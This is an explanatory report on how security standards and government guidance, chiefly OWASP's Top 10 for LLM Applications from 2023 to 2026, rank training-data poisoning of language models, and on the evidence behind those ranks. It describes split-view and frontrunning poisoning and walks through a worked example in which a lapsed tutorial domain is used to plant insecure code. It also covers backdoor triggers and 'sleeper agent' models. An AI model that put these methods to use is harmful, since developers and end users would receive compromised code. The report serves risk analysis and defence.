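# How security standards and government guidance rank training-data poisoning of language models

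## What is training-data poisoning, and what kinds of document assess it?

Training-data poisoning means adding to or altering the data that a machine-learning model learns from, in order to change how the model behaves. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the first attacks to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms, and to 2008, against spam filters. Language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, have given attackers more opportunities because developers train them on text from web pages that strangers control.

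Several bodies that write security standards and guidance now warn about training-data poisoning, though they do not always use the term for the same attack. Some of their documents rank risks, while others only name or describe them.

### How a model learns, and who can write to its data

Developers build a language model in stages, each with its own data. Vassilev and colleagues illustrate the stages with InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI.

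In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous quantity of raw internet text. For a text with tokens x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, the training program adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to lower the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The sum doesn't depend on whether the text is true or who wrote it. There is also too much text for people to check by reading it. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens.

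Anyone whose web pages a crawler fetches can therefore add text to the pretraining data. *Data poisoning*, an explainer by the security vendor Vectra AI, describes two named ways to do this. Split-view poisoning targets datasets that list web addresses instead of storing the text. The attacker buys an expired domain that is still on the list and changes what later downloaders receive. In frontrunning poisoning, the attacker edits a crowd-sourced site just before someone takes a snapshot of it for training.

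In the next stage, instruction tuning, the developer trains the model on a much smaller set of prompts with example answers, so that it responds to requests instead of just continuing text. Then people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they would prefer. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the language model generates answers and the training program adjusts it towards those that the reward model scores highly. A poisoned comparison therefore affects the language model indirectly, by distorting the reward model's scores for similar answers. Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model on the comparisons themselves, in which case a poisoned comparison affects it directly.

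Alignment data consists of instruction examples, comparisons and feedback. Fewer people can write to it than to the web, but some of them don't work for the developer. Vassilev and colleagues point out that developers may deliberately collect this data from many people. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, describes a related risk in MITRE D3FEND's *Data*: companies often hire outside services to label private datasets, and an attacker can alter the labels those services produce.

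It is not obvious which stage is easier to attack. An outsider can add a page to the web text without any credentials, but that page will be a tiny part of the text. A record in the alignment data makes up a far larger share of what the model learns from at that stage, but to plant one, an attacker must first become a contributor, bribe one or break in. Once the developer has stored the data, an insider or anyone with stolen credentials or an account with excessive permissions could tamper with either kind.

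A few systems also keep learning after release, so any user can add to their training data. In 2016, Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from Twitter users in real time. Their messages poisoned it in less than 24 hours, and Microsoft took it down.

### One poisoned record

Suppose an attacker wants coding assistants to recommend an unsafe setting. A hobbyist let the domain of a programming tutorial site lapse, but a public dataset still lists its address. The attacker buys the domain and puts the old tutorial back with one change. The sample code for an obscure networking library, here called Quillnet, now switches off the check that confirms a server's identity, and a comment says the check causes errors.

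Some months later a developer downloads the dataset. The publisher has not supplied a cryptographic hash of each page, a fingerprint of the original, as Vassilev and colleagues recommend. With the hashes, the developer would have noticed that the page no longer matched the original and dropped it. The developer's filters remove spam and duplicates, but the page passes because it reads like any other tutorial.

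In the pretraining data, the unsafe line follows the words that introduce a Quillnet connection, and training shifts the weights slightly to make that line more probable there. One page would probably make no difference if thousands of legitimate tutorials covered the same library, so the attacker chose an obscure one and may plant more copies elsewhere. Instruction tuning does not undo the change, because none of its example answers mention Quillnet. The developer's tests do not mention it either.

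After the developer releases the model, a programmer at a clinic who has never seen the page asks the assistant to connect a booking system through Quillnet. The assistant writes code with the check switched off, and the programmer keeps it because it runs. The attacker has caused this flaw without accessing the developer's computers. Anyone who can intercept the clinic's traffic can now pose as the server and read patients' details.

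If the attacker had tied the unsafe line to a rare phrase, so that the model wrote safe code until the phrase appeared, he would have planted a backdoor. A backdoor is harder to find by testing, but the phrase must also appear in the finished model's input.

The story has four links, and the probability of harm is the product of their probabilities:

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(collection | attempt) × P(effect | collection) × P(use | effect)

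"Effect" means that the model learned the behaviour and kept it through later training. "Use" means that someone's request triggered the behaviour and someone acted on the answer. Nobody has good estimates for all four terms, but separating them is still useful because it is easy to mistake evidence about one term for evidence about their product.

### Poisoning and its neighbours

Four other attacks often appear beside training-data poisoning, sometimes under the same name.

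| Attack | What the attacker changes | How it takes effect | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data poisoning | Data from which the model learns | Training writes it into the weights | Retraining on clean data |
| Model poisoning | The model's weights or files, directly | Someone installs the altered model | Replacing the model with a clean copy |
| Retrieval poisoning | A document in a store that the deployed model searches | The model reads the document while answering | Deleting the document |
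| Prompt injection | The input to an already trained model | The model follows instructions in the input | Removing the input; the effect typically ends with the session |
| Malware in a model file | Program code packed with the model | A computer runs the code on loading the file | Ordinary malware clean-up |

The last row is the easiest to confuse with the first. Vectra AI reports that in May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found that a model repository at the top of the trending list on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, had a loading program that installed password-stealing software. In July 2026 an attacker used a malicious dataset to run code on one of Hugging Face's own machines. The second attack used a dataset, but it was not training-data poisoning because no model was trained on the data.

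Planting a document that contains false facts is retrieval poisoning, and it is also prompt injection if the document contains commands to the model. Vassilev and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the design of language models, which receive data and instructions through the same channel. They classify attacks through documents that the model reads while running as indirect prompt injection. Their taxonomy separates the attacks by what the attacker must control: training data for data poisoning, the model's parameters for model poisoning, and outside resources such as web pages for indirect prompt injection. However, they also classify a supplier adding malicious code to a model as model poisoning.

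OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, defines poisoning much more broadly. In its *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, data poisoning covers the manipulation of pretraining data, fine-tuning data and "embedding data", which is text converted into the numerical vectors that many retrieval systems use to store documents. The same entry warns of malware in model files, and two of its attack scenarios involve prompt injection. It also includes cases with no attacker, in which users unknowingly reveal confidential information that a model may later repeat. The 2026 definition, which Vectra AI quotes, keeps some of that breadth by covering cases in which "an adversary (or unsafe process) manipulates data or model artifacts".

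In MITRE's D3FEND catalogue, one attack can fall under two headings. *Poison Training Data* describes an adversary who modifies a dataset or its labels, and *Poison AI Model* covers both changing a model's weights directly and training the model on poisoned data.

Evidence about one kind of poisoning may not apply to another. A malicious file on Hugging Face may be a good reason to rank "data and model poisoning" high, but it provides almost no evidence about whether anyone is tampering with pretraining text. The remedies also differ. Deleting a document from a company's own store takes minutes, while retraining a large model is expensive and may be possible only for the firm that built it.

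### The documents and their purposes

Of the documents that often come up in discussions of poisoning, only OWASP's ranks risks by importance. OWASP is a non-profit foundation whose volunteers write free security guidance. Its Top 10 for LLM Applications is a numbered list for developers, security teams and executives. OWASP (2026) describes the latest edition, published in August, as a guide to "the most critical security risks" facing such applications. Data and model poisoning ranks fifth, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. That rank applies to the whole broad category, and it doesn't show how much worse the fourth risk is than the fifth.

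NIST's report is a taxonomy meant to give researchers and security staff a common language. Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Each class has an identifier, such as NISTAML.013 for data poisoning, but the numbers are not in order of danger. They drew on a literature review, conversations with experts and their own research. They decline to recommend how much risk an organisation should tolerate because, they say, this depends on the application. Following the report is voluntary.

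MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of what attackers do, arranged by tactic (the attacker's immediate aim) and technique (the means). By Vectra AI's count, the July 2026 release holds 101 techniques and 68 case studies. Defenders use it to describe attacks in standard terms and to look up countermeasures. It does not rank risks, but since late 2025 each technique has carried a maturity label. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines three: Feasible (the technique works in a research setting), Demonstrated (it has worked in an authorised exercise or demonstration on a realistic system) and Realized (a threat actor has used it in a real incident). The labels grade the evidence that a technique works or has been used, but they do not measure how often it is used or how much damage it does. It is still easy to read them as priorities, and MITRE's own Center for Threat-Informed Defense presents the filter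 built on them as a way to "better prioritize emerging versus mature threats".

National cybersecurity agencies write advice for organisations that build or operate AI systems. Allied agencies issued joint guidance on AI data security on 22 May 2025, and Vectra AI notes that the guidance names both split-view and frontrunning poisoning. Recommending a defence against poisoning does not show how an agency ranks it against other threats, such as prompt injection, because an agency can sensibly recommend a cheap precaution against an unlikely attack.

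### What a claim about risk can rest on

Vassilev and colleagues measure risk by how much an event threatens a system and how severe the outcome would be if it happened. A claim that poisoning is a serious risk can draw on recorded incidents, demonstrations, expert opinion or threat modelling, which differ considerably in how useful they are for judging likelihood and severity.

A recorded incident is an attack or failure that happened outside a test. It shows that somebody had the motive and the means, which no experiment can do. Tay shows that strangers will poison a chatbot that learns from them live, but not how often anyone poisons a model that learns from a fixed collection of text. To estimate that rate, an analyst would need to know how many systems were exposed, what share of attacks somebody noticed, and what share of those were reported. Both shares may be low for poisoning, since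 a backdoored model can behave normally until the trigger appears. Vectra AI searched several large industry surveys and Stanford's 2026 AI Index for a figure on how often data poisoning occurs and found none. An incident also shows how severe one actual outcome was, though worse ones remain possible.

Demonstrations include laboratory experiments and authorised exercises on realistic systems. Experimenters usually make the attempt themselves, put the poisoned records into the training set by hand and then type in the request that should bring out the behaviour. This fixes the first, second and fourth terms of the product above, and the experiment measures the third. A high success rate is good evidence about P(effect | collection) for models of that size and training, but very weak evidence about how many attackers will try. What it shows about severity depends on the implanted behaviour,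 and experimenters often choose a harmless one. When Anthropic reported in 2025 that 250 documents sufficed to plant a backdoor, the behaviour was the production of gibberish, and the researchers thought it unlikely to pose significant risks in the most advanced models.

Experts can draw on knowledge that never becomes public, such as attacks that a company stopped or kept quiet about. Expert opinion is also the only one of these grounds that routinely gives a comparison between unlike risks, so a ranked list is hard to make without it. But a vote on which risks matter most combines likelihood and severity into one judgement, and outsiders cannot separate the two. The experts may also have based their views on the same few published experiments, in which case a hundred votes provide much less evidence than a hundred independent observations. Advait Patel, a security engineer whom ReversingLabs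 interviewed about OWASP's 2026 list, said that the vote reflects what practitioners worry about, while incidents show what has caused harm. Steve Wilson, who co-chairs the OWASP project, told the same outlet that the risks were purely theoretical when the community first drew up the list.

Threat modelling means working out what an attacker could do from the system's design and the attacker's access. The account above of who can write to each stage is a small example. Because threat modelling doesn't depend on past attacks, it can identify new ones before they happen. It is also the natural way to estimate the worst case, which depends on what the poisoned model can access. It is much less useful for estimating likelihood, because it can show that an attack path exists and roughly how hard it would be to use, but not whether anyone wants to use it. It can sometimes show that a path is closed.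 For example, if a company keeps user conversations out of its training data, attackers can't use the route that Tay's users took.

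## How did OWASP rank poisoning from 2023 to 2025, and on what basis?

OWASP ranked Training Data Poisoning third in its first Top 10 for LLM Applications, published in 2023. The 2025 edition, published in November 2024, renamed the entry Data and Model Poisoning and ranked it fourth. Volunteers' votes shaped both lists. The entry's contents also changed, so the drop of one place is weak evidence that voters had become less worried about tampering with training data.

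### Which risks moved

OWASP (2023) ranked poisoning third in version 0.5, an early draft, and kept it there in versions 1.0 and 1.1. The 2023 column below uses version 1.1, which OWASP published on 16 October 2023.

| Place | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Prompt injection |
| 2 | Insecure output handling | Sensitive information disclosure |
| 3 | **Training data poisoning** | Supply chain |
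| 4 | Model denial of service | **Data and model poisoning** |
| 5 | Supply chain vulnerabilities | Improper output handling |
| 6 | Sensitive information disclosure | Excessive agency |
| 7 | Insecure plugin design | System prompt leakage |
| 8 | Excessive agency | Vector and embedding weaknesses |
| 9 | Overreliance | Misinformation |
| 10 | Model theft | Unbounded consumption |

Two risks moved above poisoning in the ranking: sensitive information disclosure, in which a model reveals confidential data, rose from sixth to second, and supply chain risk rose from fifth to third. Poisoning moved above output handling, the risk that an application acts on a model's output without checking it.

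In *OWASP Warns of Growing Data Exposure Risk from AI* (Infosecurity Magazine), OWASP's Steve Wilson attributed the rise of information disclosure to "repeated incidents" of accidental exposure. When OWASP (2024) announced the new list, it also cited recent incidents as a reason for adding system prompt leakage, the exposure of a developer's hidden instructions. The announcement highlighted four changes, none of which concerned poisoning. Poisoning may have dropped to fourth for reasons unrelated to poisoning itself.

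### The two definitions compared

OWASP's version 1.0 (2023) defined poisoning as "manipulating the data or fine-tuning process". By version 1.1, the definition named pretraining, fine-tuning and embedding data. Embedding data had been in the definition for more than a year when the 2025 edition came out.

| | OWASP's *LLM03* (version 1.1, 2023) | OWASP's LLM04 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Data an attacker may alter | Pretraining, fine-tuning and embedding data | The same |
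| What the attacker introduces | Vulnerabilities, backdoors or biases | The same |
| What suffers | Security, effectiveness or ethical behaviour | Security, performance or ethical behaviour |
| Wider harms | Worse performance, exploitation of downstream software, damage to reputation | Worse performance, biased or toxic content, exploitation of downstream systems |
| Why outside data is riskier | Model creators don't control it and can't be confident in its content | It may contain unverified or malicious content |
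| Backdoors | Named without explanation | Explained, with a warning that tests may miss them |
| Models from shared repositories | Not in this entry | Included |
| Malware in model files | Not in this entry | Included |

The core sentence barely changed, and the additions are in the last three rows. The 2025 entry warns of "malicious pickling", which abuses pickle, a Python format for saving objects, because loading a pickle file can run code hidden in it. It also warns that a backdoor could turn a model into a "sleeper agent".

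The 2023 list already covered tampered models in its supply chain entry. In one scenario, an attacker poisoned a public model and offered it on a marketplace such as Hugging Face. In another, an attacker poisoned public datasets to create a backdoor during fine-tuning. The 2025 edition therefore expanded the poisoning entry to include risks that the supply chain entry already covered, and the supply chain entry continued to cover training data and models. In *Thoughts on the 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLMs release*, the blogger rharang objected that OWASP had not adequately distinguished the two.

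The meaning of "embedding data" also became less clear. In 2023, OWASP described embedding as a way of preparing text for training a language model. The 2025 description no longer mentions training. The 2025 edition also has a separate entry on vectors and embeddings in systems that retrieve documents, so retrieval poisoning could plausibly go under either that entry or the one on poisoning.

Neither version names preference comparisons or human feedback as a target. The 2025 entry doesn't discuss instruction tuning either, although one of its references is a paper on poisoning models at that stage. Instruction examples do fit under fine-tuning, but they fit the 2023 wording, which described a typical fine-tuning dataset as inputs paired with desired outputs, better than the 2025 wording, "adapting models to specific tasks". The 2023 entry mentions reinforcement learning once, suggesting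 its use in training other models as a defence. A developer who worked only from these entries could easily overlook the people who supply preference comparisons.

OWASP broadened its definition of poisoning more than its remedies. The 2025 entry lists ten remedies, including tracking where data came from, vetting data vendors and watching the training loss for anomalies. None tells a developer to scan a downloaded model file for malicious code. The blogger rharang mainly complained that OWASP did not advise putting training data under access control, since an attacker can contaminate cleaned data again. The 2025 entry does recommend restricting which data sources a model can reach, but that doesn't restrict who can write to the data.

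### What the 2025 entry offers as evidence

The entry contains five attack scenarios and eleven references. Sorting the scenarios is easy, because all five are threat modelling:

- An attacker biases a model's output through its training data or through prompt injection.
- Poor filtering lets toxic data into the model.
- A competitor writes false documents for the model to learn from.
- An attacker inserts misleading data through prompt injection.
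- An attacker plants a backdoor that could lead to stolen data or hidden commands.

None of them names a victim, a date or a model. The toxic-data scenario doesn't even need an attacker.

OWASP's 2023 list identifies real incidents in some entries, but it does not mark any of its four poisoning scenarios as having happened. The supply chain entry marks two scenarios as real: an attack through a vulnerable Python library, which OWASP links to OpenAI's first data breach, and a malicious package on a public software registry. The denial of service entry names an incident at the software company Sourcegraph.

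The references are more varied, and sorting them takes some judgement.

| Ground | Scenarios | References | Which references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | 0 | 2 | The Tay chatbot; malicious models on Hugging Face that targeted data scientists |
| Demonstration | 0 | 5 | PoisonGPT; poisoning during instruction tuning; poisoning web-scale datasets; exploiting pickle files; Sleeper Agents |
| Expert opinion | 0 | 3 | Explainers from CSO Online, Towards Data Science and the security firm Cobalt |
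| Threat modelling | 5 | 1 | An article on model repositories as the "next big" supply chain target |
| Total | 5 | 11 | |

The three explainers fit the "expert opinion" label only loosely, because they mostly introduce the subject to newcomers. The talk on web-scale datasets could also count partly as threat modelling, because much of what makes it interesting is who could change the data. Reclassifying one or two items would not change the overall breakdown much.

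Four of the entry's eleven references concern tampered models, model files or the sites that distribute them: PoisonGPT, the pickle exploits, the article on repositories and the malicious models on Hugging Face. The other seven are three demonstrations, three explainers and one reference on Tay, which learned from live conversations. Tay is the only recorded incident of training-data poisoning in the entry. The entry cites no incident in which someone poisoned a language model through a fixed training collection, which is the case most readers will have in mind when they worry about text from the web.

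Six of the references, including Tay, had already appeared in 2023. Of the five new ones, three concern model files or repositories and two concern backdoors. The number of incidents rose from one to two, but neither edition includes a case of training-data poisoning more recent than Tay.

The 2023 entry described attacks on data for fine-tuning and embedding as "most common" but gave no count or source. The 2025 entry does not say how common any form of poisoning is.

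### How the project reached its order

In *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, a chapter of his O'Reilly book, Wilson recounts how he started the first list. In spring 2023 he collected research papers and blog posts, summarised them with ChatGPT and asked it to draft a Top 10 in the format of OWASP's older list for web applications. He sent the draft to Jeff Williams, who had written the first web list, and Williams encouraged him. Wilson had not mentioned that ChatGPT generated most of the draft.

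The published 2023 version involved many more people. OWASP counts nearly 500 experts, more than 125 of them active contributors. They brainstormed for a month, wrote up 43 threats, and cut the list to ten over several rounds of voting. Small teams then revised the entries and opened them to public review. OWASP's account of the method includes neither the ballot wording nor the vote totals, so it is impossible to tell by what margin poisoning won third place.

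Wilson later told ReversingLabs, in the reporter's paraphrase, that the risks were purely theoretical at first. Taken literally, that is too strong, because the supply chain entry included real attacks, but it is close to true for poisoning. The poisoning entry included a real case, Tay, but Tay predated the chatbots the list was about and learned in an unusual way. The rest of the entry relied on experiments, commentary and reasoning about possible attacks.

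The 2025 revision is more fully documented. Wilson told Mello, in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM 2.0*, that a survey of practitioners was one of the main drivers of the revision. He said the team wanted expert opinion on risks that might not be showing up in its data, so a risk could rank high even if the data contained no cases of it.

OWASP's April 2024 roadmap scheduled a vote on the existing entries for the second half of that month. Contributors could then propose new entries until mid-June by filling in a template. According to ITSPmagazine's *The 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLMs*, anyone could join the project's discussions to observe or contribute.

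OWASP's newsletter of June 2024 listed 34 candidate entries for its list, some of them rewrites of old entries. One candidate was Backdoor Attacks, and another, on retrieval and fine-tuning, included data poisoning among several risks. From 16 to 30 June, members voted on whether to add each candidate to the list, combine it with an existing entry or ignore it. The vote was about how to organise a document, so members could take part without any view on how often an attack happens or how much damage it does.

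The project posted the raw results on GitHub. OWASP summarized them in its July 2024 newsletter, reporting that agents and retrieval systems figured prominently, system prompt exploits had gained importance, and prompt injection had "very high priority". The summary did not list poisoning among the trends.

OWASP held the last ballot for the 2025 list in October 2024, asking members in a special newsletter to choose their ten favourites from twelve candidates by the 15th. If voters ticked ten names without ranking them, a risk that everyone considered tenth would have scored as high as one that everyone considered first. But OWASP had said in its July newsletter that it planned a vote "for ranking", so voters may have put their choices in order. The team finalised the list on 23 October, according to *Meeting October 23 2024 Finalizing The 2025 Top 10 And More!* (2024), an episode of the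 LLM Top 10 Bi-Weekly Project Meetings podcast. In its November announcement, OWASP credited brainstorming, voting and feedback from professionals, but gave no vote totals. Neither the announcement nor the entry gives the margin by which poisoning placed fourth.

The project invited organisations to contribute records for this edition between 20 May and 30 June 2024, and told members in its July newsletter that the data would "form the basis" for the new version. But Wilson told ReversingLabs that 2026 was the first time the project had enough data to carry real weight in the decision, and the project's leaders described every edition as built on judgement. The 2026 edition gave incident records a quarter of the weight.

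Gartner's *OWASP top 10 for LLMs*, an undated online poll, asked 169 participants which of the 2023 risks most concerned them for the immediate future. Poisoning came third there too, with 21%, but output handling came first with 40%, and prompt injection, which OWASP has always put first, came seventh with 13%. These differences show how much a vote depends on the voters and the question. Two self-selected groups agreed on poisoning's place, but this supports the rank only slightly, particularly since the people polled were choosing from OWASP's own list.

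### What a wider category does to a rank

Broadening an entry can raise its rank even if none of the threats inside it has changed. Suppose that 30% of voters would pick training-data poisoning if it stood alone, 20% would pick malware in model files and 15% would pick direct tampering with a model's weights. (These figures are invented.) If OWASP merges the three, and each voter supports the merged entry whenever they would have supported any part of it, its share must be at least 30%, the largest of the three, and could be as high as 65% if no voter cares about more than one. If the preferences are independent, the share is

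1 − (1 − 0.30)(1 − 0.20)(1 − 0.15) ≈ 0.52.

If the categories were merged, training-data poisoning would appear under a heading that about half the voters chose, though only 30% were worried about poisoning itself. Merging also raises incident counts, because the combined category includes every case from each of its parts. The malicious models on Hugging Face added to the 2025 reference list in this way.

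Poisoning still fell in 2025, perhaps because the other entries, several of which had also changed, gained more. If voters behaved as in the example, training-data poisoning on its own would have ranked fourth at best against the same entries, because removing the other threats from its entry could only have reduced its votes. This inference is weaker if some voters disliked the broad entry for its vagueness and would have preferred a more specific one.

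The wide category is defensible, because vetting suppliers helps against both poisoned datasets and tampered models. But it gives no separate rank for poisoned training data, which readers need to judge that danger. The 2023 entry already covered more than poisoning, since it included users who accidentally fed confidential information into training. The contrast between the editions is therefore less sharp than it would be if theearlier category were solely about data poisoning, as Tenable's *What You Must Know About the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* describes it.

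It is unclear how broad a category the voters had in mind. OWASP's *V2 (2024) New Entry Submissions* (2024), a planning page for the revision, already used the name Data and Model Poisoning on 27 September, before the final ballot. But the page still listed Backdoor Attacks as a separate candidate, under the same lead author, and so did the October newsletter. Backdoor Attacks did not make the final ten, but the published poisoning entry has a passage on backdoors, a backdoor scenario and two new references on them. The team probably merged Backdoor Attacks into the poisoning entry. If it did so after the vote, members chose a narrower entry than the one OWASP published in fourth place.

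## How has OWASP's 2026 edition used incident data, and what did that do to poisoning?

For the 2026 edition of its Top 10, OWASP checked the practitioners' vote against 6,639 records of flaws and failures in AI systems, and gave those records a quarter of the weight. Data and Model Poisoning fell from fourth to fifth only because Excessive Agency rose from sixth to third. Excessive Agency is the risk that a model has more tools, permissions or independence than its task needs.

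It is much less clear whether the incident records raised or lowered poisoning's rank. To tell, a reader would need poisoning's place in the vote, its place in the incident data and the number of records that fell under it, but neither OWASP's announcement nor the detailed press and vendor accounts of the edition give any of these.

### From 7,714 records to a quarter of the weight

Much as before, hundreds of practitioners voted on which risks matter most. Separately, the project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. It then built classifiers, which are programs that assign texts to categories, to sort the records. Steve Wilson told ReversingLabs that 6,639 records had enough detail to sort, which left out about 14%. The project used the sorted records to rank the risks a second time, then combined the two rankings, giving the vote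 three quarters of the weight.

Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) quotes the project leads' reason for giving the vote more weight than the incident records. They call the list "a consensus product" and don't think "one noisy year of data" should overturn practitioners' judgement. That doesn't explain why the vote has three times the weight. If the vote and the records were independent, unbiased estimates of the same quantity, the most accurate blend would weight each by the inverse of its variance, so 3 to 1 would be right if the records had three times the vote's variance. But the two don't obviously estimate the same quantity. Using the same weights for all ten risks also ignores that the records can't be equally informative about each one. A chatbot's wrong answer may make the news within a day, whereas a poisoned model may never attract attention.

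OWASP has combined data and judgement differently before. For the 2017 edition of its older list, on web applications, it planned to let data determine eight of the ten entries, while also recognising a need to be "forward looking" (OWASP, 2017). Under that rule, prompt injection would have needed one of the other two places, because it would have missed the top ten on the 2026 incident data alone. The incident data would also have mattered far more to poisoning than it could in the 2026 edition, where it had a quarter of the weight.

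Miessler, in *OWASP Top 10 lists are art not science*, objected that companies submitted the data behind earlier OWASP lists, and that each company's data favoured the vulnerabilities its business depended on or its staff had learned to find. The 2026 project avoided that bias by taking its records from public databases. Those databases have their own biases, though, which probably matter more for poisoning than for most other risks on the list.

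### What such records can show about poisoning

A vulnerability database lists flaws in products. A typical record identifies the product, the affected versions and what an attacker could do. Researchers often report a flaw before anyone exploits it, so some of the 6,639 "incidents" are probably not attacks or failures that happened outside a test.

This format suits a bug that lets a model file run hidden code, but not a hundred misleading web pages that someone planted for a crawler to find, because there is no faulty version of a product to list. A database of harms can include a case in which a chatbot gave dangerous advice, but the people who reported the case would rarely know what was in the training data. Both kinds of source would probably miss poisoned training data more often than they miss, say, a leak of customer records.

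The classifiers add another uncertainty, because even a small error rate can distort the count for a rare category. Suppose that 50 of the 6,639 records really concern poisoning, that the classifiers recognise 90% of those, and that they wrongly assign 1% of all the other records to poisoning. (These figures are invented, and the accounts of the edition report no error rate.) The count for poisoning would be

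0.90 × 50 + 0.01 × 6,589 ≈ 45 + 66 = 111.

More than half of the records classified as poisoning would be unrelated to it, even though the classifiers had correctly judged whether poisoning was involved for about 99% of the corpus.

Some records could also reasonably fit under more than one heading. OWASP's 2025 supply chain entry covered the integrity of training data. If the 2026 entry still does, a record about a poisoned public dataset could count towards either supply chain risk or poisoning.

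Retrieval poisoning already fell under both the poisoning entry and the vectors and embeddings entry in 2025, and it could also count as prompt injection. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) treats instructions planted in a model's persistent memory or document store as a form of prompt injection, and lists memory persistence among the additions to that entry. If the classifiers put each record under only one entry, the count for poisoning would depend heavily on how they handled these overlaps.

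### Why poisoning is now fifth

Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) compares the rankings in the two editions. The last column of the table below adds what Invicti and Help Net Security report about the vote and the records.

| Risk | 2025 | 2026 | Vote and incident records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | First in the vote, outside the top ten in the records |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | Vote and records agree |
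| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | Both support the rise |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 | Not reported |
| **Data and model poisoning** | 4 | 5 | Not reported |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 | Voters drove the rise |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Near the bottom of the vote, near the top of the records |
| Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | 7 | 8 | Not reported |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | 9 | Not reported |
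| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 | Not reported |

Poisoning fell from fourth place in OWASP's 2025 edition to fifth in the 2026 edition because excessive agency moved above it. Prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and supply chain stayed above poisoning, and no other entry crossed it in either direction. Supply chain, which was immediately above poisoning in both editions, also fell one place.

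Excessive agency rose from sixth in the 2025 list to third in the 2026 list, and that move alone accounts for every change in the top five. Lower down, unbounded consumption moved to sixth, misinformation to seventh and output handling to tenth. The other six risks, including poisoning, kept their order relative to each other.

The fall alone therefore doesn't show whether anyone now considers poisoning less serious. Support for it could even have grown between the editions if support for excessive agency grew more. Advait Patel told ReversingLabs that output handling's drop was "a relative move on a crowded list". That applies at least as well to poisoning, which fell only one place, compared with five for output handling.

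Excessive agency rose for reasons that have little to do with training data. Organisations now connect models to email, files and databases and let them act, so a manipulated model can do more damage. OWASP (2026), in its announcement of the edition, quotes Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, who called excessive agency the risk on which expert judgement and the record agree most clearly. A Japanese column, NTTデータ先端技術's *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), also attributes the change to the spread of agents, and notes that OWASP added little to the entry's text. If so, broader coverage does not explain the entry's rise.

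The emphasis on agents may partly reflect who is doing the interpreting. *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Wilson, who co-led the edition and argues that the hardest problems now lie outside the model, is also an executive at the security company Exabeam. This is a reason for some caution about the commentary, but it doesn't show that the ranking is wrong.

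### How did OWASP combine the vote with the records?

A weight of one quarter could mean several things. The simplest is an average of places, in which a lower score is better:

score = 0.75 × (place in the vote) + 0.25 × (place in the records).

Prompt injection ranked first in the vote and below tenth in the incident records. If it ranked twelfth in the records, its score would be 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 12 = 3.75. If sensitive information disclosure ranked second in both, its score would be 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 2.00. That lower score would put disclosure first, but the published list has it second.

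The exact places hardly matter. Even at eleventh in the records, the best place outside the top ten, prompt injection would score 3.50, and it would have had to come fourth or higher to beat 2.00. Interpreting the agreement on disclosure loosely doesn't help much either, because disclosure would have had to come ninth or lower in the records for prompt injection at eleventh to overtake it. So OWASP either used another rule or made an exception for prompt injection.

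Here is how some other rules would treat the two risks, with prompt injection again first and twelfth, and disclosure second in both:

| Rule, with the 75/25 weights | Prompt injection | Information disclosure | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of places | 3.75 | 2.00 | Disclosure |
| Ten points for first place, down to one for tenth and none below | 7.50 | 9.00 | Disclosure |
| One divided by the place | 0.77 | 0.50 | Prompt injection |
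| Average of vote share and share of records | Depends on the shares | Depends on the shares | Either |

A blend of shares, or of some other scores that preserve the size of each lead, seems the likeliest. It needs no exception for prompt injection, and both a vote and a count of records naturally produce such figures. Write v for a risk's share of the vote and d for its share of the records, with subscript 1 for prompt injection and 2 for disclosure. Prompt injection stays first if

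0.75v₁ + 0.25d₁ > 0.75v₂ + 0.25d₂, or equivalently v₁ − v₂ > (d₂ − d₁)/3.

For example, if disclosure made up 20% of the records and prompt injection 2%, a lead of just over 6 percentage points in the vote would be enough.

The project leads describe this slightly differently, saying that a quarter of the weight can move an entry by a "tier" when belief and evidence diverge sharply. ReversingLabs reports that this balance determined every final rank. If OWASP did sort the risks into tiers, such a sharp disagreement would probably have lowered prompt injection, but it stayed at the top. Citadelo attributes this to expert opinion, which could mean either that prompt injection led the vote by a very large margin or that the project leads chose to keep it there.

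The rule OWASP used to combine the vote with the incident records is uncertain, and the figures for poisoning are missing. If OWASP took a weighted average of places, poisoning would score 5.25 if it came fourth in the vote and ninth in the records, 5.00 if it came fifth in both, and 5.00 if it came sixth in the vote and second in the records. Each of these is compatible with fifth place overall, but the records would have lowered poisoning's place in the first case and raised it in the last.

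If OWASP blended shares instead, poisoning could have placed fifth even if the project found no records of it. It only had to stay ahead of unbounded consumption, which placed sixth. If unbounded consumption made up 12% of the records and poisoning none, poisoning would have needed a lead of a little over 4 percentage points in the vote.

Invicti describes information disclosure as the one entry on which the vote and the data "fully agree", which implies at least a small disagreement about poisoning. It identifies only two sharp divergences, on prompt injection and misinformation, so the gap for poisoning was probably moderate. But Invicti doesn't say whether the vote or the data ranked poisoning higher. Its wording is also loose, since it later names excessive agency as the entry where vote and data agree most clearly.

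### Prompt injection, misinformation and the "defense effect"

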